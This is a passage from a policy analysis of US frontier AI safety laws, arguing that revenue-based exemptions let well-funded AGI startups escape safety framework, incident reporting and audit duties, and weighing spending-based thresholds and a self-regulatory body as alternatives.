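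The bill would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Officials could use this power if training became cheaper and too many ordinary companies came under the law. But if a new method let small companies build dangerous models with much less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them, and by then the method might have spread.

Meeting a threshold also doesn't guarantee that a company's precautions are good enough. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that no existing law requires developers' safety practices to match the risk. The states require large developers to write a framework and follow it, but mostly let them decide what it promises. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the independent audit as the main addition in Illinois, and that audit will check whether a company followed the rules.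 The federal bill would go further by having licensed organisations judge whether protections were adequate at developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years. None of the six startups is close to those figures.

### Should startups be exempt?

The best argument for exempting startups is that safety rules have fixed costs. A safety framework takes many hours to write, and an audit may cost nearly as much for a small company as for a large one. If complying cost $5 million a year, a startup with $50 million would spend a tenth of its money in the first year, while the same sum would be a tiny share of OpenAI's budget. Such rules could protect the incumbents from competition. California's lawmakers said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The same reason for setting a high threshold is given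 by Ball and Ramakrishnan, who also want to save regulators' limited time for the companies that matter most.

This argument fits most startups, but not the one in the example. That company has $2 billion, so the same $5 million would be 0.25% of its money and under 4% of what it spent on one training run. It has no revenue because it chose research over sales, so its lack of revenue is weak evidence that it can't afford a safety framework.

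A startup with limited assets also has less reason to prevent damage it could never pay for, as the liability calculation showed. An exemption based on revenue therefore removes a legal duty from some of the companies that may need it most. Without that exemption, regulators would still spend little effort on startups that will never build a dangerous model, because a compute threshold already excludes most of them. Few can pay for a $140 million training run.

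The exemption could also be narrower. Telling the state that a large training run has begun would cost almost nothing. Reporting incidents costs little unless there are many, in which case the public has a strong interest in knowing about them. A short framework would take more work, and yearly audits would probably cost the most. Lawmakers could require everything except the audits from any company that spends more than $100 million on a frontier model, and add audits once it spends more or starts to sell. That would keep most of the benefit of the exemption while covering companies like SSI.

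Anthropic, an incumbent, suggested something similar in a July 2025 proposal for transparency rules. Its example thresholds were about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. A company would need to meet only one, so a lab with no customers could be covered because of its spending. Anthropic has an interest in rules that also bind its rivals, but this design would close a gap in the state laws.

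In essays from late 2026, Dario Amodei goes beyond transparency and calls for legislation to help slow development of the most capable systems. Revenue would be a poor test of who should be covered by such a law. It would have to apply to a startup close to the leaders, even one without a product, but could exempt a large company that was years behind. It would also have to cover training and internal use, because a limit on releases alone would let SSI continue while Anthropic waited.

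Another proposal would have the industry write and enforce its own rules under government supervision, as stockbrokers do in the United States. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Its rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers, and companies could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics worry that the industry would capture it. For startups, the danger is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would dominate it and write rules to suit their own products. Reserving seats for smaller developers and independent experts would help, but a startup that had not released anything would still need a clear test for when it had to join.

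California has an early chance to change its test. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027, and every year after. These updates must help ensure that "large frontier developer" applies to well-resourced companies. A startup with $2 billion is well resourced by any ordinary meaning. The department must also prefer tests that outsiders can verify and that a company can apply before it starts training. Revenue is easy to check, but a revenue test reaches an AGI startup too late. Spending on chips is harder to see, though suppliers have the invoices, and a test based on it would bring the company under the fuller rules while its model was still in training.
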